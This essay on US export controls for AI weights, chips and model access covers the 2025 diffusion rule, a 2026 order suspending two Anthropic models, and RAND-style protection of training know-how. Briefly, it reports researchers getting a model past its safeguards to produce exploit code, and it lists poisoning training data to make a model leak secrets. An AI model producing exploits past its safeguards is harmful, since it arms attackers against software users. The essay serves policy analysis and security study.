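In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports with both civil and military uses, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, covered the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains that any later training counted towards the total. BIS did not think any existing model had reached the threshold, but expected the most advanced ones to do so soon.

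The rule did not apply to published weights, or to unpublished models trained with less computing than the largest published model. Stopping a company from exporting a model weaker than one anyone could download would have achieved little. The effective threshold would therefore have risen whenever someone published a bigger model. The rule also exempted private adaptations of published models, as long as the extra training stayed below 10^25 operations or 10 percent of the training total, whichever was higher.

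Exporters needed a licence for every destination unless they qualified for an exception. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) lists 18 places outside the United States for which BIS expected to approve applications, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and much of western Europe. It expected to refuse them for everywhere else, including Poland, a NATO member. But the rule created exceptions for weights and a way to approve data centres in advance. A developer could in principle store and run its weights in other countries if whoever held them met the rule's security standards. This broadly resembled the 1973 security agreement with France, except that the standards were the same for everyone.

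The rule also covered weights that had never been in the United States, if the developer had trained them on chips subject to American controls. Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) gives the example of a Chinese company that would have needed a US licence to transfer its own model to another Chinese company inside China. BIS would probably not have found out about the transfer unless the company had applied for a licence.

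A computing threshold is convenient because a developer can calculate it before anyone knows what the model can do. But it has the same weakness as the temperature limit that failed to contain Pratt & Whitney's turbine technology, because it measures something that only roughly tracks ability. At the eight-month halving rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite for computing needs, two years later a developer could match a model that had just reached the threshold by using:

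10^26 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^25 operations

The newer model would be just as capable, and its developer could have exported the weights without a licence.

### The withdrawal and what followed

Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, argued that the rule would keep the most advanced AI from adversaries while letting allies share the benefits. Most of the objections reported in FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* were to the rule's limits on chips. A trade group feared the limits would fragment supply chains, and the chip maker Nvidia complained that they covered technology found in gaming computers.

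On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of its requirements, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, saying it would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements. The administration seems to have dropped the weights control mainly because it was in the same document as the chip controls. BIS promised not to enforce the rule but did not formally repeal it until November 2026, so the weights control stayed in American regulations for another eighteen months.

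The Trump administration wanted other countries to build on American AI rather than Chinese AI. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program, which invites groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications for sale abroad. The government supports the proposals it selects with financing and diplomacy, but the packages must still comply with export controls. In each proposal, the companies name the target countries and specify who will own and run the data centres. Officials could use these proposals to negotiate how a foreign customer will hold the weights, although the order set no specific rule about weights.

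BIS also began using conditional licences for chips. In January 2026 it said it would consider exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), the exporter must confirm that no banned user will get access to the chips, even remotely, and the importer must screen its own customers. Like the CFM56 licence, these licences let hardware leave the country with restrictions on access to it. However, the chips are not kept in a locked room, and the buyer does much of the checking.

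### Three days after launch

The administration became more cautious about releasing models in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Anthropic withheld the model from the public because it was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and gave it to selected companies and organisations for defensive work under Project Glasswing.

On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for developers to show their most capable models to the government up to 30 days before release. Forrest notes in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (2026) that the benchmarks for deciding which models qualify may be classified. The developer and the government would then choose "trusted partners" for early access. On 5 June, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, called for faster use of AI in national security.

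Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, had much stronger safeguards. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required a licence before Anthropic could export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

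The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, though the regulations do not count permanent residents as foreign persons. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The letter did not specify the danger. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit. If so, the order denied foreigners an ability they could already get from a Chinese model.

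Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government has not published its own assessment. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). He said another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), does such assessments. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

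The order was also poorly suited to the danger. An American criminal could have used the same trick as a foreign one, so a rule based on nationality would have left much of the risk in place. The order stopped Americans from using the trick only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. The Commerce Department used its export-law power over transfers to foreigners to address what was mainly a problem with a product's safeguards.

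### How access came back

Lutnick relaxed the requirement on 26 June. His second letter let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. The partners were American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models, writing that a licence was "no longer required", as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. The controls had lasted 18 days, and customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

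By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The company made four commitments as well:

- It would give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
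- It would quickly report serious ways around those safeguards.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would work towards a common voluntary standard for the industry.

No public document makes Anthropic's commitments binding, although they resemble the conditions of a licence. They mostly concern what the US government gets to see and include little about foreign customers, whereas the 1973 conditions mostly limited what France could do with the engine.

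### Is using a model an export?

Export law is simplest for physical objects. A shipped engine crosses a border, where a customs officer can inspect it. Information can reach a foreigner without crossing a border, so the law treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's own country. For example, an engineer in Ohio who shows a French visitor a controlled drawing has made a deemed export to France.

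A remote service gives the customer neither the object nor the information behind it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which letting someone use software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on BIS's website when the June letter contradicted them.

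Weights themselves are easier to fit into the law. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology. BIS took the same position in the 2025 rule by classifying weights as 4E091, in which the E stands for technology (software would be D). It therefore treated weights as a kind of know-how, although a customer could run them like a program.

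Someone who sends Fable 5 a question sees no weights, architecture or source code. The Harvard essay expects the government to reply that access amounts to a release because of distillation, but doubts this would succeed. BIS has said that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The deemed export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The distillation argument is stronger in practice than in law, because Chinese laboratories have collected millions of Claude's answers. But it would justify action against customers who gather answers on that scale, not a Canadian who asks one question.

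Lutnick also made an odd choice of legal instrument, an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never this broadly. The letter cited two provisions. One allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other concerns exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia, so it is a weak basis for cutting off users in Canada or Japan.

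Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The government withdrew the requirement a week later, so a court may never rule on that argument.

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS explicit power over remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks that power now. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes spell out powers that an agency already has.

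### Rented chips

BIS went ahead without the bill. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will rent large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers data centres that already have the chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously said that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, and doubts that it has the authority for every part of the new rule. BIS calls the rule an extension of existing controls. It also maintains that renting such chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026)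 reports with some disbelief.

The new threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how much computing a group of chips can do. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays TechCrunch's estimate that this is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. One H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. A customer renting exactly that many could reach the 2025 threshold in:

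10^26 ÷ (750 × 10^15) ≈ 133,000,000 seconds ≈ 4.2 years

In practice it would take much longer, since chips rarely run at full speed. The new rule therefore covers customers who are far from training a model that the old rule would have controlled. It limits how fast a company can compute, whereas the 2025 threshold was based on the total computation used to train one model.

The rule is about chips, but it may also apply to some hosted models. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that a licence is also needed when remote access is used to train or supply models for companies from the listed countries. A data centre in Malaysia that ran an American model mainly for Chinese customers might therefore need one. The rule also repealed the 2025 framework, apparently without replacing it with any other general control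 on weights.

### What negotiation adds and what it costs

The engine licence, the weights rule and the Fable 5 order gave companies very different amounts of warning and room to bargain.

| | 1973 engine licence | 2025 weights rule | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covered | One engine core and one partner | Unpublished weights above a computing threshold | Two named models |
| What foreigners could still have | Finished cores under seal | Answers anywhere; weights in favoured countries or under security standards | Nothing at first |
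| When the company learned the terms | Before exporting | Four months before it had to comply | Three days after launch |
| Time taken | Early 1973 to late September for conditional approval | Withdrawn after four months | Lifted after 18 days |

In 1973, officials used negotiation to separate the useful parts of the deal from the risky ones, so finished cores could go to France without the design data. A general threshold can't make such distinctions for each customer, and the June order made none. The first sign of one came two weeks later, when Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5.

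A company with a licence also knows that it may proceed. Anthropic says that the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. This did not protect the company, because the testing did not amount to approval. Under a licence, the officials who worried about a way around the safeguards would have had to raise it beforehand or explain why they had changed their minds.

The disagreement between departments in 1973 improved the result, because the Defense Department's complaints about security led to the agreement with France. Kessler said that no such review across departments took place before the Fable 5 letter and that the rules did not require one. Skipping it saved time, but a State Department official might have asked what would happen to allies who were using Mythos 5 to find security flaws in their own systems.

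The main drawback of negotiation is delay. General Electric waited most of 1973 for its approval and lost little, because its engine received no orders until 1979. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 nine weeks after it announced Mythos Preview. A licence for Mythos Preview that took as long as General Electric's would have arrived months after the model's successors. The 30 days in Trump's executive order are more realistic, particularly if the review runs alongside the developer's own tests.

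Bargaining after an order is faster but less fair. Anthropic lost sales and goodwill every day offline, so it had a strong reason to agree to whatever would end the dispute. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence institute RUSI, warns that without a common standard each developer will negotiate alone and on different terms. Kessler encouraged this fear when a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary process. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal".

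### Should governments control weights and access?

The best argument for controls is that developers don't bear all the harm if a dangerous model reaches the wrong people. A company under pressure to launch may also overrate its own safeguards. In June the government received a report that someone had bypassed the safeguards on a version of the most capable hacking model available, and it could not immediately know how much the method allowed. An 18-day pause does little harm compared with the attacks on banks or power grids that might otherwise have followed.

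The order worked so quickly only because Anthropic had kept Fable 5's weights, since nobody can recall published weights. If a government uses this power often, it will most hurt developers who kept control of their models, and customers may turn to published models that nobody can switch off. RUSI expects the episode to strengthen calls in Europe for home-grown AI and to help Chinese developers, who give away many of their models' weights. Cremean had already argued in *AI Export Controls* (2025) that many controls on AI software would be ineffective and that any new ones should be narrow.

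Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law, with clear technical grounds. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it argued that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow flaw would stop almost all new releases. This is probably true, since Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently make a model impossible to trick.

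The case for requiring a licence is stronger for exporting weights than for giving access to a hosted model. A government can cut off access at any time, so it can wait for evidence of danger and then act narrowly. But no later order can bring back weights that have leaked from a data centre abroad, so the conditions have to be in place before the weights are exported. Exports can also be reviewed more slowly, because planning and building a data centre takes far longer than opening an account. By the end of 2026, however, Washington had shown that it would cut off access overnight and had dropped the only rule that set conditions for sending weights abroad.

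## Protecting the know-how behind a model

A developer whose weights never leak can still lose its lead if a rival learns to train an equally good model. General Electric faced little risk of this kind for decades, because few companies could make a competitive core even after taking one apart. The equivalent know-how in AI is algorithmic insights, which seem to spread much faster.

### What the know-how consists of

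Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, in their RAND study on protecting this knowledge, sort it by when a developer uses it. Some insights apply before and during training, such as a new architecture, a more stable training procedure or a better way to clean and mix the data. Others, such as rewarding the model for answers that people prefer, apply after training and are usually much cheaper. A third group makes a finished model run faster or answer better. Their definition excludes weights, raw datasets and anything already public.

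Knowledge of failed experiments matters too, because a rival can use it to learn what not to try. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of V3, the model underlying R1, but said this excluded its earlier research and experiments. Analysts put DeepSeek's total hardware spending at well over $500 million, although it presumably used the machines for other work too. A rival with the finished recipe could skip much of the earlier research.

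An insight often exists in several forms. The same training recipe may be in the company's code, a design document, chat messages, a slide for managers and the memories of the people who worked it out. A valuable insight can also be brief. Experts in the RAND study thought that even an idea as important as the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of today's chatbots, could leak through an overheard phone call.

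### What stolen weights reveal

A thief can read some of a model's design from a stolen weights file. The sizes and arrangement of its blocks of numbers show how many layers the model has, how wide they are and whether it contains specialised sub-networks. The thief can sometimes also extract passages of the training text by running the model.

The weights file does not record which data the developer threw away, in what order the model saw the rest, how the developer graded its answers, or which earlier runs failed. A thief who wants to train the next model has to work these out, much as someone who etches a turbine blade still has to work out how the foundry cast it.

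Companies that publish their weights still seem to think this knowledge is worth keeping secret. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable releases of open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. None came with the training data details that the Open Source Initiative requires to call a model open source. However, some of the companies may be more worried about copyright suits than about rivals.

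### How RAND studied the problem

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their study, which extends RAND's five security levels for weights, in July 2026. They consulted 20 experts, ten of whom met in San Francisco in May 2025 while the others took part separately. The experts judged which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and which defences would work. The researchers converted yes-or-no answers into five-point scores, looked for places where attackers outmatched the defences, and adjusted the levels accordingly. They also interviewed eight experts and reviewed past cases of espionage.

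A high score therefore means that most of the experts thought an attack was possible, not that they thought it was easy. Most of the experts were security specialists. Only one listed expertise in AI research and one in AI safety, so the study is a better guide to how secrets leak than to how the precautions would affect research.

The researchers identified 44 kinds of attack, 38 of which also apply to weights. Of the six new ones, three involve watching or listening, whether from outside a building, with devices hidden inside it, or over someone's shoulder. The other three are getting secrets from former employees, drawing them out of current employees in friendly conversation, and tampering with training data so that a model later leaks secrets.

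These methods work because an insight can be so small. A limit of 40,000 bytes a second would delay the theft of a large model's weights by most of a year, but a page of notes is about 3,000 bytes:

3,000 ÷ 40,000 = 0.075 seconds

RAND's second level for weights keeps them on servers and off laptops, which removes many opportunities for theft. Labs can't confine insights this way, because researchers need them for their daily work. The experts worried most about people, and thought that even amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

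### Five levels of protection

Each level for insights includes the measures of the levels below it and of the matching level for weights. The main additions are:

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | One amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Intrusion detection; private copies of AI tools for internal tests |
| ISL2 | One professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Sharing only with teams that need to know; encrypted devices; exit procedures for leavers; protection for whistleblowers |
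| ISL3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments with codewords; screening of new staff; monitoring for unusual behaviour; no personal devices or removable storage |
| ISL4 | A state operation with 100 specialists, a year and up to $10 million | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; two-person access; shielded rooms; review of publications; strict travel policies |
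| ISL5 | A top-priority state operation with 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion | Isolated buildings; government-cleared staff; no remote work; possibly living quarters on site |

The main measure is to divide the knowledge into compartments, so that no one person or break-in exposes all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a fictional researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how well her company's secret training recipe works with different mixtures of data.

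When an employee asks about a model's recipe at a company with no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and the employee downloads it to her laptop. At ISL2, the team that owns the recipe sends her a summary. At ISL3, someone with access to the recipe writes a version that leaves out its techniques, and the system logs the transfer and raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged anything before. At ISL4, two people must approve the transfer, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. At ISL5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Two researchers from that team prepare the summary, a security officer checks it, and two people carry it over on a storage device.

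General Electric told Snecma about the gas leaving the engine core but not how the turbine blades survived. An AI lab could share information with its researchers in a similar way, but they couldn't easily ask follow-up questions. An engine has a fairly stable boundary between its core and its fan, whereas AI researchers often don't know in advance which details of one another's work will matter.

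The experts largely agreed on the first two levels and on the need for compartments. They disagreed about shielded and soundproofed rooms. People from the intelligence services mostly considered these essential against states, while some cybersecurity specialists thought them unnecessary or too expensive. Companies have to decide before they face a state attacker, because suitable buildings and staff vetting can take years to arrange.

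### Staff and the courts

Even at ISL5, researchers can resign. Most leading American AI developers are in California, where courts generally don't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. People who leave may not take files or disclose trade secrets, but they may use their general skill and experience, which are hard to separate from those secrets.

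A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI shows the difficulty. In September 2025, xAI accused OpenAI of stealing its trade secrets, a month after suing a former xAI employee, according to Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 and permanently dismissed an amended version on 15 June.

The amended case was mainly about Xuechen Li, an xAI engineer who gave a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month* reports that xAI accused him of discussing information connected with its Grok 4 model, and said OpenAI was behind in training techniques he understood. Lin replied that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he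 might have revealed any. OpenAI says Li never worked there and that it never obtained any of xAI's secrets. The ruling doesn't establish whether Li told OpenAI anything useful, but a company that suspects such a leak will struggle to prove it.

Theft is easier to prove when the thief copies files. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026) reports that he took more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one system. This know-how is more about the machinery for training models than about training methods. In 2023 Ding founded a company in China, and one of its documents said it just needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and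 a China startup*.

In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports a sentence of one day less than 12 months. Ding is appealing. In the August ruling, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Yet Ding kept uploading files for about a year, which suggests that Google's defences against insiders at the time fell short of ISL3.

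### Publication and rediscovery

Rivals have been able to get much of the know-how without stealing it. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it the following year. Developers have become more secretive since, but a new product can still show competitors that an idea works.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but withheld the model's full reasoning and the details of its training. About four months later DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, with a paper explaining how it was trained. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the concept of reasoning models as an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse engineer. DeepSeek's rediscovery may not have been fully independent, since OpenAI accused it of distillation. But once DeepSeek had published its method,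 any laboratory could use it without querying OpenAI's models.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The gap between open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, and closed ones gives a rough idea of how quickly others catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared their scores on a combined index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a closed model had first reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap depends partly on the date chosen, because it widens by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

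Other estimates of the lag in general ability are similar. Epoch AI found that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026, and Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla calculated 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer gap in hacking skills. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months for these skills, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

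The real gap is probably larger. Raschka compares only models that the public can use, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The essay *how far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although some of the difference may come from outside companies running the open models badly. It is also hard to tell whether the gap is closing. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging old and new models by a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was designed.

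None of these figures directly measures how fast insights spread. A company may learn a method within weeks but wait months for enough chips to use it, in which case the lag overstates how long the secret lasted. It may also match a model through distillation without learning how the developer trained it, in which case the secret lasts longer than the developer's lead. Some companies publish their weights late or keep their best models closed.

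Hiring is unlikely to be the whole explanation. American companies can most easily recruit from the leading laboratories, yet Ergo was about three months further behind than Kimi.

### Should developers restrict insights?

People who favour restriction argue that insights are worth more than any one model because they improve every model that follows. The Defense Science Board made much the same argument about jet engines in 1976. Insights can also partly make up for a shortage of chips, which weakens chip export controls. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that techniques used after training may deserve particular attention, because they are cheap enough for a small team to apply to a published model.

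Critics reply that secrecy buys little time and slows down the people who practise it. Halving the computing needed every eight months, the historical rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, implies that a rival whose methods were four months out of date would need this much more computing to match the leader:

2^(4 ÷ 8) ≈ 1.4 times as much

A rich company could probably afford this, but a Chinese laboratory short of chips might not manage it. The average also obscures the value of rare insights, such as the transformer, which are worth far more than four months of ordinary progress.

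Restriction also has drawbacks outside the company. RAND warns in another study of AI security that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and create barriers for small firms. Safety research could suffer too, because outside researchers find it harder to explain a model's faults if they don't know how the developer trained it.

The history of training models on human preferences offers reasons both to keep methods secret and to publish them. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the technique in 2017, partly as work on AI safety, and it later helped turn language models into useful chatbots. A competitor that had secretly learned it early would have gained an advantage with every model it trained. But if the two companies had kept it secret, other safety researchers could not have tested or improved it.

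The experts at RAND's workshop disagreed about whether the secrets were worth the burden of strong security, though neither side generally denied the burden or the threat. The answer depends on the secret. ISL4 would make little sense for an idea that rivals can see in the product within a day. It makes more sense for a method that leaves no visible trace, that few employees need and that others might take years to find.

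One of RAND's suggested boundaries separates general methods from those specific to dangerous capabilities. A developer could guard the dangerous methods closely and still publish most of its safety research. But the boundary would be hard to draw, because a technique that makes a model better at programming will probably also make it better at hacking.
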